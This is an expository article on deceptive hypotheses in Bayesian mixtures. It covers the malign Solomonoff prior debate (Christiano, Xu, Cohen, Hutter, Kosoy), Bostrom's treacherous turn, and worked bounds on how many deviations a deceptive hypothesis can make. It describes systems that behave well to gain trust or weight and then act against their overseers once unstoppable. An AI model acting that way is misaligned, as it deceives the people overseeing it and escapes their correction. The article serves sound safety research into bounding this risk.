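# Deceptive hypotheses in Bayesian mixtures: gaining posterior weight and spending it on deviations

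## Bayesian mixtures, deceptive hypotheses and the treacherous turn

A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages the forecasts of many hypotheses, giving each a weight based on its initial plausibility and its record so far. Statisticians use such mixtures in ordinary work, and AI theorists use them as an idealised model of learning. In the 2010s, theorists began to worry that one of the hypotheses might predict correctly for a long time, gain weight by doing so, and then predict falsely when doing so serves some end of its own. Writers on AI safety call such a hypothesis malign, treacherous or deceptive. The mixture has some protection, because every false prediction that the learner checks against the facts reduces the hypothesis's weight. This limits how many such errors the hypothesis can make before its weight is too small to matter.

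### Prediction round by round

In each round of sequence prediction, the learner uses a record of everything observed so far to assign a probability to each possible next observation. It then sees the next observation and adds it to the record. The observations can be bits, words, camera frames, or the actions of a person the learner has to imitate. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation given the record. For example, one hypothesis might always give rain a probability of 0.8, whatever happened before, while another might run a complete simulation of the atmosphere.

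Before any data arrive, each hypothesis has a prior weight, which is its share of belief, and these weights add up to 1. Updating on data turns them into posterior weights. The mixture's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under the current weights. The true hypothesis is the one whose probabilities actually generate the data. It can still be uncertain about outcomes: if the weather is partly a matter of chance, the true hypothesis may give rain a probability of 0.8 on a day that turns out dry. A setting is realizable when the mixture includes the true hypothesis with positive prior weight. This is a strong assumption, but a useful one. For agents that plan with a mixture over candidate environments, *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) recalls the standard result that the prior weight of the true environment controls the prediction error. A higher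 prior weight on the truth puts a lower limit on how much total error the mixture can make.

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the weights again add up to 1. For example, A, B and C are three hypotheses about rain in a certain town. A and B both give rain a probability of 0.8 today, C gives it 0.4, and it rains.

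| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability it gave to rain | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The products sum to 0.70, which is also the probability of rain that the mixture gave that morning. C has lost weight and B has gained some, but B still has half of A's weight, as it did at the start.

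For comparing two hypotheses, then, the useful quantity is the odds, one weight divided by the other. The division by 0.70 affects both weights equally and cancels, which leaves

new odds of B against A = old odds × (probability B gave to the observation ÷ probability A gave to it).

After a thousand rounds, the odds are the prior odds times a product of a thousand such ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds start at their prior value and each round adds one term. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is a factor of two in the odds. C began at odds of 1 to 2 relative to A, or −1 bit. The rainy day added log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.8) = −1, so C is now at −2 bits, or odds of 1 to 4, as in the table. For B, the day added log₂(1) = 0.

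One common way to set prior weights is to treat hypotheses as computer programs and favour short ones. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use this as an example for a learner that imitates a human demonstrator. A program's prior weight is proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Their posterior weight applies the rule above in one step, multiplying the prior weight by the product of the probabilities that the program gave to the demonstrator's choices. Each extra bit of program halves the prior weight, so the log prior ratio between two programs is the difference in their lengths. A program ten bits longer than the true hypothesis starts at −10 bits, or odds of 1 to 1,024. These figures are hard to measure, however, because the lengths depend on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues concede that there are no clear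 criteria for choosing one.

### What makes a hypothesis deceptive

Suppose A in the example is the true hypothesis, and B agrees with A on every day except one. On that day the town will use the forecast to decide how much water to release from its reservoir, and B gives rain a probability of 0.1 because whatever produces B's forecasts would gain from a flood. Until then, no observation can distinguish B from A.

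B is a deceptive hypothesis because it predicts correctly to keep its posterior weight and predicts falsely at moments chosen for their effect. A deviation is any prediction by a deceptive hypothesis that differs from the true hypothesis's prediction in the same round.

C is merely wrong. Its forecasts differ from the true ones wherever its rule doesn't fit the world, regardless of how anyone will use them. It loses posterior weight from the first day onward.

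A deceptive hypothesis is hard to distinguish from one that errs at random by error rate alone, because the two differ in where their errors fall. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 rounds are important. A hypothesis that makes a random error on 1% of rounds errs about 1,000 times and spoils about one important round. A deceptive hypothesis can spoil all 100 important rounds with only 100 errors. The Bayesian update doesn't take into account which rounds are important, because its only inputs are the probabilities and the observation. The same false forecast, followed by the same weather, reduces B's posterior weight as much on the day of the reservoir decision as on a day when nobody looks at the forecast.

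### Why a mixture might contain one

A rule for assigning probabilities has no goals of its own, so the definition needs an explanation of where the goals come from. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave one in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu (2020) set it out in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computer program and weights each by its length, as above. No real machine can compute this prior, but theorists use it as a model of a learner with the richest possible set of computable hypotheses.

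The Solomonoff prior penalises programs for their length but not for their running time. A very short program can therefore carry a large weight even if it takes an extremely long time to run, and some short programs simulate whole universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few local rules and can form very elaborate structures. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading output from one cell would take about 16 bytes in total, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

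Beings with preferences might evolve in such a universe. They could discover that their physics is simple, infer that their universe carries weight in the predictions of anyone elsewhere who uses the Solomonoff prior, and realize that they could control part of those predictions by controlling the right cell. But a program loses all its weight if it gets the learner's past data wrong. So the beings would have to simulate the learner's world and output what happens there until a decision they care about comes up, and then output something else.

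Xu also estimates how much such beings could gain by concentrating their efforts. They can ignore every learner whose version of the prior gives their universe little weight, which by his guess leaves between one in a million and one in a billion learners. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which leaves perhaps one decision in a thousand. Together, these restrictions give the program that contains them an advantage of roughly 30 to 40 bits. Xu acknowledges that these figures are uncertain, and they are too rough to rely on.

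An obvious objection is that a program that predicts correctly N times and then switches should be longer than one that simply carries on, because the switch takes code. Xu replies that the code need not contain the switch. The program specifies a physics and a starting state, and the inhabitants of the resulting universe come up with the plan to predict well now and deviate later. This explains how a program could switch without extra code for it, but does not establish that a universe with its inhabitants is a shorter description of the data than the true hypothesis, or even a competitive one.

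In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would be an extinction risk, including Christiano's. They note that the beings in his argument would have to pick the learner's world from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. They argue that a predictor should prefer the hypothesis that the data come directly from that distribution, with no beings involved, because it is much simpler. Both hypotheses, they add, must also specify where in the world the observations come from. Whether their objection succeeds depends on whether it takes fewer bits to define an "important world" directly than to specify a simple physics that will give rise to creatures interested in such worlds, and neither side has reliably counted the bits for either.

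Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved closer to Christiano's view after earlier scepticism. He was persuaded by the point that a Solomonoff learner does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It needs bits to explain why its data come from a robot's sensors and not, for instance, from the inside of a star, and a hypothesis in which beings simulate only decision-makers explains this in few bits. He still has considerable doubts, because the simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about influencing universes they can never reach. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted beneath Xu's essay, is less reassured. She expects the problem in any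 sufficiently powerful learner that favours simple explanations and frames its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs and outputs, whether or not the learner is computable.

The arithmetic of weights takes the prior weight of the deceptive hypothesis as an input, so it is the same whoever is right. If Wyeth's guess is correct, that prior weight is very small.

### The treacherous turn

Two years before Christiano's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described similar behaviour in a whole AI system. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines a future in which everyone has concluded from long experience with driverless vehicles and military robots that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then build a promising general AI and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect the world.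 It behaves cooperatively and the results are as good as they could be, so the researchers let it out, with disastrous consequences.

Bostrom calls the reversal the treacherous turn. While an AI is weak, it behaves more and more cooperatively as it gets smarter. When it becomes strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation", forms a "singleton" (a single power that no rival can oppose), and begins to optimise the world directly by the criteria its values imply. On this account, good behaviour in the sandbox is poor evidence of good intentions, since a friendly AI and a patient unfriendly one would both display it. In the terms used above, a test that both would pass with equal probability does not change the log odds between them.

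Bostrom warns against defining the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might accept its own termination because it expects the programmers to give its successor similar goals, or it might malfunction in a way that leads engineers to trust the next system more. *Superintelligence* also counts cases where the AI had no earlier plan and nothing to hide. An AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy may please him in the intended manner for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in his brain would achieve the goal better. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* uses the term more broadly, for any system that performs well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, with or without deception. The sense relevant to mixtures is the narrower, strategic one, in which a system switches from cooperating to pursuing its own ends once it expects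 the switch to succeed.

A deceptive hypothesis roughly fits that description, with correct prediction in place of cooperation and posterior weight in place of strength. But Bostrom's AI waits until nobody can stop it, so what its conduct reveals after the switch no longer matters. After a deceptive hypothesis deviates, it is still only one of the hypotheses being averaged, and if the learner keeps comparing forecasts with observations, the next Bayesian update can reduce its weight. How often, then, can a hypothesis with weight in the mixture use that weight to cause deviations?

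## How predicting well raises a deceptive hypothesis's weight

A deceptive hypothesis can change the learner's forecast only if it has enough weight to move the average, and in a large mixture almost every hypothesis starts with far too little. Predicting well raises its weight by an amount that depends on how well the other hypotheses predict. It can gain enormously on hypotheses that are simply wrong, but it can gain on the true hypothesis only by luck. If the true hypothesis isn't in the mixture, a deceptive one can keep gaining on the honest ones for as long as it predicts better than they do.

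### Gains on wrong hypotheses

Suppose a mixture gives a deceptive hypothesis a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, and the true hypothesis 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Nearly all the remaining weight is on hypotheses that are wrong in ordinary ways. The log prior ratio is +20 bits, or odds of about a million to one in favour of the deceptive hypothesis. Researchers disagree about whether any deceptive hypothesis has such a lead, but this example illustrates what happens if one does.

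Suppose that the deceptive and true hypotheses both predict every observation with certainty, and that each observation refutes half of the wrong hypotheses, measured by weight.

| Observations so far | Share of wrong hypotheses | Share of deceptive hypothesis | Share of true hypothesis | Odds, deceptive to true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 1 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | 2²⁰ |
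| 20 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,025 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 2²⁰ |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 2.1 million | 2²⁰ |
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 in 1.05 million | 2²⁰ |
| 60 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.999999 | 1 in 1.05 million | 2²⁰ |

After 20 observations, the deceptive hypothesis still has almost no effect on the mixture's forecast, but after 40 the forecast is practically the same as the hypothesis's own. Anyone judging the learner by its results would see only improvement, because the deceptive hypothesis has been right every time.

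The true hypothesis's weight has grown by the same factor, about a billion, but it started much lower. The odds between the two hypotheses stay the same because both gave the same probability to every observation.

The assumption that half the wrong hypotheses fail each time is a simplification, but Michael Cohen defended something close to it in the comments on his 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced his imitation-learning paper with Hutter and Nanda. Christiano had suggested there that the correct model of a human demonstrator might have a prior weight below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴. Cohen replied that if the learner's first observation were a paragraph of English, at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted some other text. As long as half keep failing at each observation, the time needed to eliminate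 the wrong hypotheses grows only with the logarithm of the odds in their favour. In the example, 30 halvings overcome odds of a billion to one.

Cohen also considered the case where the only serious rivals left to the true hypothesis could predict correctly but erred on purpose. The true hypothesis's weight would then depend mainly on its ratio to the weight of the deceptive hypotheses, and its tiny prior weight would no longer matter much. In the table, the true hypothesis likewise ends with a share of about 2⁻²⁰, which comes entirely from the 20-bit gap.

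### Gains on the true hypothesis

A deceptive hypothesis that has made the same predictions as the true one for a million rounds has exactly the same odds relative to the true one as it had at the start. A long record eliminates deceptive hypotheses that would already have deviated, but it is no evidence against those that would deviate later. Extending the trial from 60 observations to 60 million would therefore leave the last row of the table almost unchanged. Agreeing with the true hypothesis also doesn't increase the deviation budget, which is the number of bits the deceptive hypothesis can lose before its odds fall too low to affect the mixture's output.

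The odds can move only in rounds where the two forecasts differ, and then the deceptive hypothesis may be lucky. On the day of the reservoir decision, the true hypothesis gave rain a probability of 0.8 and the deceptive one gave it 0.1. If it rains, the odds of the deceptive hypothesis shrink by a factor of 8. But there is a 0.2 chance of a dry day, to which the deceptive hypothesis gave 0.9, and in that case its odds grow by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. The average factor is

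0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Let p(x) be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to an outcome x, and q(x) the probability that the deceptive hypothesis gives to it. Outcome x occurs with probability p(x) and multiplies the odds by q(x) ÷ p(x), so the expected factor is

Σ p(x) × (q(x) ÷ p(x)) = Σ q(x) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers the outcomes that the true hypothesis considers possible. The p(x) cancels, leaving a sum of the deceptive hypothesis's own probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. It falls below 1 if the deceptive hypothesis puts some probability on outcomes that cannot happen.

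A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. When the data come from the true hypothesis, the odds of any hypothesis against the true one form a supermartingale. Classical proofs that Bayesian learning finds the truth rely on this inequality, as Grünwald points out in *The Safe Bayesian*. The inequality holds after every possible history, so it applies to a deceptive hypothesis no matter when it deviates.

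The inequality also limits how far the odds can rise by luck over the whole future. Under Ville's inequality, a standard result about supermartingales that are never negative, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. The odds behave like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 coin, plays games that are fair or worse, and stops on reaching c coins. The gambler's expected final fortune is at most 1 because none of the games favours the gambler. If the chance of reaching c were greater than 1/c, that outcome alone would push the expected fortune above 1.

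In the running example, the deceptive hypothesis therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever turning its 20-bit lead into a 30-bit lead, however long the learner runs. Its chance of ever reaching a 40-bit lead is at most about one in a million. A hypothesis can reach the limit by giving heads a probability of 1 on each of ten tosses of a fair coin. It then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of multiplying its odds by 1,024, and otherwise its weight falls to zero and stays there. The same limit applies to any group of hypotheses taken together, because a sum of supermartingales is a supermartingale.

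Cohen used this property to answer an objection from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, in the same comments. Hubinger imagined deceptive hypotheses that imitate the truth perfectly until they have pushed it out of the small set of top hypotheses the learner uses, and then all deviate together. Cohen replied that the inverse of the truth's posterior weight is a supermartingale, so he didn't see what could push the truth out. This inverse equals 1 plus the sum of the other hypotheses' odds against the truth, and none of those odds rises in expectation. In the running example, the inverse falls from 2⁵⁰ to just over 2²⁰ as the deceptive hypothesis comes to dominate the mixture.

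Cohen's answer shows that a deceptive hypothesis can't gradually displace the truth by behaving well, but Hubinger's scenario can still cause harm. If the learner ignores every hypothesis with less than a thousandth of the leader's weight, it will ignore the truth in the running example as soon as the deceptive hypothesis leads. Cohen accepted that the outcome depends on the cutoff. The learner never stops consulting the truth if the cutoff is low enough, but it stops fairly soon if the cutoff is too high.

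### When no honest hypothesis is exact

All of this requires the true hypothesis to be in the mixture. Cohen's post assumes that it is, because an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. This is reasonable for an idealised learner that can use every program, but harder to accept for a real one. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, remarks that we rarely know that a model class contains the exact process that generated the data. He works out what Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is wrong and each observation may depend on all the earlier ones.

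Shalizi's central quantity is the divergence rate of a hypothesis. It is the long-run average, per round, of the log probability that the actual process gave to the observation minus the log probability that the hypothesis gave to it. The rate is zero for an exact hypothesis and positive for one that keeps predicting worse than the actual process. Under his conditions, the posterior weight concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence rates, even if none of them is correct.

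For a deceptive hypothesis and the best honest approximation, this means that the log odds change in the long run by

honest hypothesis's divergence rate − deceptive hypothesis's divergence rate

in each round. If the deceptive hypothesis predicts better, the difference is positive and it earns a surplus of weight simply by continuing to predict. Grünwald gives the corresponding formula for independent observations, where the expected gain in a single round is the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences from the true distribution.

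One of Shalizi's examples is a source that produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second 1 of each pair is certain. A hypothesis that uses only a fixed number of recent symbols can't predict this source perfectly, because those symbols may all be 1s, which doesn't show whether the run so far is odd or even in length. Suppose the best honest hypothesis uses the last symbol and the deceptive hypothesis uses the last two. Their divergence rates are about 0.208 and 0.126 bits per symbol, so the deceptive hypothesis has a surplus of about 0.082 bits per symbol. On average, it gains 20 bits in about 245 symbols and over 800 bits in 10,000.

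A 20-bit gain, which had a probability of at most about one in a million when the mixture contained the true hypothesis, is expected here after a few hundred rounds. The deceptive hypothesis also keeps gaining bits after that, so it can go on deviating indefinitely if it loses fewer bits per deviation, on average, than it gains between deviations.

A hypothesis that predicts better gains posterior weight regardless of what it will do later, whether or not it is deceptive. Shalizi compares Bayesian updating to natural selection, with hypotheses as competing replicators and likelihood as their fitness. The danger depends on whether the best predictor in the mixture happens to be deceptive.

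Christiano suggested that a deceptive hypothesis could gain weight if it contained beings who noticed that the learner's prior was poor, replaced it with a better one, and so worked out more quickly what was generating the data. An honest hypothesis with a fixed and slightly wrong rule would fall behind. If the true hypothesis is in the mixture but has a very small prior weight, the deceptive hypothesis's advantage is instead a large initial lead over the truth, part of which it loses while its inhabitants are still learning. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that simple programs contain such beings or that such programs would predict better than every honest program of similar length.

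A hypothesis can also be more likely to gain a lot of weight by luck when the honest hypothesis is only an approximation. The supermartingale argument relied on p(x) cancelling, which happens only if the hypothesis in the denominator is exact. Suppose a coin is fair, an honest hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.6, and a second hypothesis gives it 0.3. The honest one is closer to the truth, so the log odds of the second fall by about 0.1 bits per toss on average. But heads multiplies those odds by 0.5 and tails by 1.75, so the expected factor is 1.125. Because this is greater than 1, Ville's inequality doesn't apply. The chance that the odds will at some point reach 1,024 times their starting value is between 7% and 10%, compared with a limit of 0.1% if the honest hypothesis were exact.

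Grünwald's remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, which is 1 for ordinary Bayesian updating and smaller for a learner that reacts less to each observation. If η is small enough, about 0.34 for this coin, the expected factor returns to 1 or less. The right value depends on the unknown true distribution, so his algorithm runs the learner at several rates and chooses the rate with the smallest cumulative prediction loss.

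A lower learning rate restores the limit on how much weight a deceptive hypothesis can gain by luck, but one that really predicts better still gains weight. At half the usual rate, it gains half as many bits per round and loses half as many with each false forecast. Any head start from the prior stays the same size, so it can offset twice as many later false forecasts of the same size.

### Is the deceptive hypothesis simpler than the true one?

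If the true hypothesis is in the mixture, a deceptive hypothesis's expected posterior odds relative to it are no higher than its prior odds, so the prior odds matter a great deal. If the two prior weights in the running example were swapped, the same sixty observations would leave the true hypothesis with nearly all the weight and the deceptive one with about a millionth. For priors that favour short programs, the prior odds depend on which of the two has the shorter program, and by how many bits.

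Cohen's best guess in his exchange with Christiano was that the deceptive program is longer than one that only computes the truth. The deceptive program has to compute the truth to predict correctly, and it must also decide when and how to deviate. The part that computes the truth should therefore be simpler than the whole program when used alone as a hypothesis.

Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program. He gave the example of a program that runs a second program, then runs the second program's output as a third. The third program can be longer than the first, just as a short program can compute a billion digits of pi. If the truth is a detailed simulation of a human, the shortest program that produces it may be one that works out the simulation by reasoning, and an agent with its own aims could be doing that reasoning.

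He anticipated the obvious answer, which is to take whatever reasoning the agent uses to compress the human and make it the outer program, without the agent's aims. For Christiano, the real question is whether this is always possible. If it is, the learner can use the simplest hypothesis that fits the data and needs no further protection. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on protection in case it was wrong.

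Christiano's counterexample shows that Cohen's argument is not a proof, because the length of a part sets no upper or lower limit on the length of the whole. But the counterexample doesn't show that the shortest deceptive program is shorter than the shortest honest one.

The two also differed over the size of the gap. Christiano wrote that if the programs are a trillion bits long, an extra 100 bits for the honest one would not be surprising. He would be more surprised if the shortest honest and deceptive programs were within 0.0000001% of each other in length (1,000 bits, or odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰), unless skills and values separate very cleanly. Cohen had pictured the difference as random noise of some number of bits, without relating it to the length of the programs. Elsewhere in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave significant probability to malign hypotheses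 having at least 2¹⁰⁰ times the total prior weight of the true one, compared with the 20 bits in the running example.

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy proposed changing the prior to keep the ratio down. Kosoy would use a simplicity prior for the physics of the world and a separate prior for the link between that world and the learner's data. The second prior would favour rules that are easy to compute, even if they take many bits to describe, so the deceptive hypothesis would save little by shortening the link. Christiano doubted that anyone could get every detail right, and feared that an attacker would exploit whatever gap remained. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless, because beings who evolved in universes that a biased prior favours would mostly target universes with the same bias.

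Cohen and Hutter later objected to Christiano's argument on the grounds that the hypothesis is simpler without the beings, which is a concrete version of Cohen's claim about parts and wholes. They add that intelligence alone doesn't lead to such a scheme. The beings would also have to be undeterred by the resources it would take, its likely futility and the impossibility of checking whether it worked, and a hypothesis needs bits to specify beings like that. Finally, they argue that if the explanation with beings were simpler, we should also believe it about our own lives and conclude that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding us our observations.

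Christiano had already answered a similar argument from Kosoy, which she later marked as mistaken. He said that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer might reason about which parts of reality are important, even if reality doesn't work that way. The argument from our own lives therefore requires the learner's formal prior to closely match what we find plausible on reflection, and Christiano doubts that we can write down such a prior. Cohen and Hutter's point about the complexity of specifying the beings doesn't depend on this match, and is the stronger of their additions.

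In 2021, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, rejected an argument that a hypothesis containing an agent must be more complex than one without an agent because it needs a model of the world plus something extra. He replied that nobody knows how to prove such a bound, and that a proof would remove the problem of deceptive hypotheses, because a learner could then use the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. He also thought the extra part might add very little complexity. A hypothesis must already describe goals and planning to predict data about people, and a deceptive hypothesis could reuse that description for its agent's goals and plans.

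Hubinger thought that even a proof would settle less than Demski suggested. Neural networks have built-in biases toward some hypotheses over others, which may have little to do with program length and might favour deception even if the shortest programs were always honest. Demski agreed, and said that in that case he would argue strongly for replacing neural networks with methods closer to the theoretical prior, although he acknowledged that this would mean giving up a lot.

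## What a deviation costs, and why the total is capped

The less probability a deceptive hypothesis gave to the actual outcome, the more weight it loses for a false forecast. If every deviation reduces its lead by at least a certain number of bits, a hypothesis with a finite lead can deviate only so many times before it has too little weight to influence the mixture. In the running example, where the deceptive hypothesis leads by 20 bits, it can make at most six or seven fairly confident false forecasts.

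### The cost of one deviation

After t rounds, the log odds of the deceptive hypothesis against the true one are

log prior ratio + log₂(q₁ ÷ p₁) + log₂(q₂ ÷ p₂) + … + log₂(qₜ ÷ pₜ),

where qᵢ is the probability that the deceptive hypothesis gave to the observation in round i, and pᵢ is the probability that the true hypothesis gave to it. Rounds in which the two agree add zero, so the log odds depend only on the starting value and the deviations.

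In the simplest case, the world is deterministic and the true hypothesis gives probability 1 to everything that happens. If the deceptive hypothesis gives the actual outcome of a round probability d, its log odds against the true hypothesis fall by log₂(1/d) bits. For example, a hypothesis that gives 15/16 to a false outcome and 1/16 to the real one loses 4 bits, which divides its odds by 16. The size of the loss doesn't depend on how many rounds came before.

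If d is 0, the hypothesis's weight becomes zero, and no later success can restore it, because every later update multiplies that zero. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, remarks that such a predictor drops out of the mixture. So a hypothesis can deviate with complete certainty only once, however large its lead. It would gain little from the certainty anyway, since a forecast that puts 99.9% on the false outcome is almost as persuasive and loses it only about 10 bits.

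In a deterministic world, the deceptive hypothesis also can't recover what it has lost. The true hypothesis already assigns probability 1 to every outcome that occurs, so no ratio in the sum can exceed 1. In a noisy world, the deceptive hypothesis may regain some bits by luck, but the supermartingale argument shows that large gains are unlikely.

### Counting the deviations

The number of deviations that count depends on how much weight a hypothesis needs to influence the learner. The control threshold is the lowest odds, relative to the true hypothesis, at which the deceptive hypothesis can still change the learner's output. This threshold depends on the decision. If a learner acts on the likelier of two outcomes, a hypothesis needs about half the weight or more to mislead it. If a learner cancels a launch whenever it estimates at least a 1% risk of an explosion, a hypothesis with far less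 weight can influence it.

Suppose each deviation costs at least c bits. Before its nth deviation, the hypothesis has already made n − 1 of them, so its log odds are at most the log prior ratio minus (n − 1) × c. For the nth deviation to have any influence, this figure must still be at or above the log control threshold. Rearranging gives the cap:

number of influential deviations ≤ (log prior ratio − log control threshold) ÷ c + 1, rounded down.

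If the hypothesis starts below the threshold, the number of deviations is zero. The "+ 1" is there because the learner checks a forecast only after using it, so the hypothesis needs enough weight when it deviates. The weight it has left afterwards matters only for the next attempt.

In the running example, the wrong hypotheses have almost no posterior weight left after 60 observations, and the deceptive hypothesis leads the true one by 20 bits. Suppose the deceptive hypothesis now starts to deviate, each time assigning probability 15/16 to a false outcome.

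| Deviation | Log odds just before it | Share of deceptive hypothesis | Mixture's probability for the false outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 0.999999 | 0.94 |
| 2nd | 16 | 0.99998 | 0.94 |
| 3rd | 12 | 0.9998 | 0.94 |
| 4th | 8 | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| 5th | 4 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 6th | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 7th | −4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 8th | −8 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The hypothesis makes six deviations at even odds or better, which matches the cap of 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6. The sixth is borderline because the mixture then assigns the false outcome a probability of 47%. A learner that always acts on the more likely outcome would make five mistakes, while one that reacts to a risk of that size would make six.

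If a 1% share of the posterior is enough for influence, the threshold is odds of 1 to 99, or about −6.6 bits. The hypothesis can then lose 26.6 bits instead of 20 before reaching the threshold, and the cap rises to seven deviations. This increase is small given how much easier the learner is to sway. The mixture's forecast is nearly as bad at the fourth deviation as at the first, but the hypothesis's influence collapses over the next three or four.

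A larger lead also adds few deviations, because the cap depends on the logarithm of the odds. Doubling the odds adds one bit, a quarter of what a 4-bit deviation uses up. With the lead of 2¹⁰⁰ that Christiano took seriously, a single hypothesis could make only 26 such deviations at even odds or better, and with a lead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ it could make 251.

The number of deviations also depends on how strongly each forecast must favor the false outcome. With the same 20-bit lead, a hypothesis that gives the false outcome 75% loses 2 bits each time, so it can deviate eleven times while its odds are even or better. At 99.9%, it can deviate only three times. To make the false outcome the more likely of two, the hypothesis must give the real one a probability below 1/2, so it loses more than one bit each time.

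Suppose instead that the true hypothesis has the higher prior weight, by 10 bits. Once the wrong hypotheses are gone, the deceptive one has a share of about 0.1%, and in a deterministic world its share can never be higher. That is below both the 1% threshold and even odds, so it has no influential deviations at either threshold. If the truth leads by only 5 bits, the deceptive hypothesis has a share of 3%, which allows one deviation above the 1% threshold and none at even odds.

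### The same limit, seen from the mixture

The cap applies to a single deceptive hypothesis, but a more general bound limits the mixture's own errors, whichever hypothesis caused them. It uses the log loss, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability a predictor gave to what happened. A predictor that gave the outcome probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits.

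Summed over many rounds, a predictor's log loss is the log loss of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. The mixture's probability for a sequence is the average of the hypotheses' probabilities for it, weighted by their prior weights. This average can't be smaller than any one of its terms. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w and gave the sequence a probability P, the mixture gave it at least w × P. Taking logarithms,

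mixture's total loss ≤ true hypothesis's total loss + log₂(1/w).

Sterkenburg calls the difference between the two losses regret. He proves that the bound holds for every finite sequence and every hypothesis in the mixture. In a world without chance, the true hypothesis has no loss, so the mixture's total future loss is at most log₂(1/w).

The true hypothesis in the running example has a prior weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the mixture can lose at most 50 bits from the start. After 60 observations, the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of about 2⁻²⁰. The same bound applies with this as the new prior weight, so the mixture can lose at most about 20 bits from then on. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) uses this step in one of its proofs.

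The mixture lost the other 30 bits while learning. While the wrong hypotheses still had nearly all the weight, each observation refuted half of them, so the mixture gave that observation a probability of about 1/2 and lost about 1 bit. The deceptive hypothesis caused none of this loss, since its predictions were right every time.

The deceptive hypothesis can cause nearly all the remaining loss. In the six deviations where it has even odds or better, the mixture loses 4.00, 4.00, 3.99, 3.92, 3.09 and 0.91 bits, a total of 19.91. The mixture loses less than a tenth of a bit in the seventh and all later deviations combined. The losses fall below 4 bits toward the end because the true hypothesis has enough weight to pull the mixture's forecast toward the real outcome. If the true hypothesis had instead led by 10 bits, the mixture's total future loss from the deceptive hypothesis would be at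 most 0.0014 bits.

Applying the bound again makes a big difference when the truth has a tiny prior weight. The weight Christiano suggested for the correct model of a human gives an initial bound of at least 10¹⁴ bits, which is too large to be reassuring, but hypotheses that fail in ordinary ways may use up most of that allowance during the first stretch of data.

A bound on log loss also limits the number of wrong predictions. Suppose there are two possible outcomes and the learner always predicts the likelier one. Whenever the learner is wrong, the mixture assigned the actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2, so it lost at least 1 bit. If the mixture can lose at most 20 more bits, the learner can make at most 20 more mistakes, however the deceptive hypothesis divides up its deviations. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the version for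 the Solomonoff prior. On a binary sequence that a deterministic program can produce, the learner makes no more mistakes than the length in bits of the shortest such program.

They also point out that if the shortest program is longer than m bits, the result doesn't guarantee fewer than m mistakes in the first m rounds. With a 50-bit bound, the learner could be wrong in all of the first 50 rounds. Changing the programming language changes the bound only by a constant, but a perverse choice can make every program longer than m bits, making the constant so large that the guarantee is useless over the period that matters.

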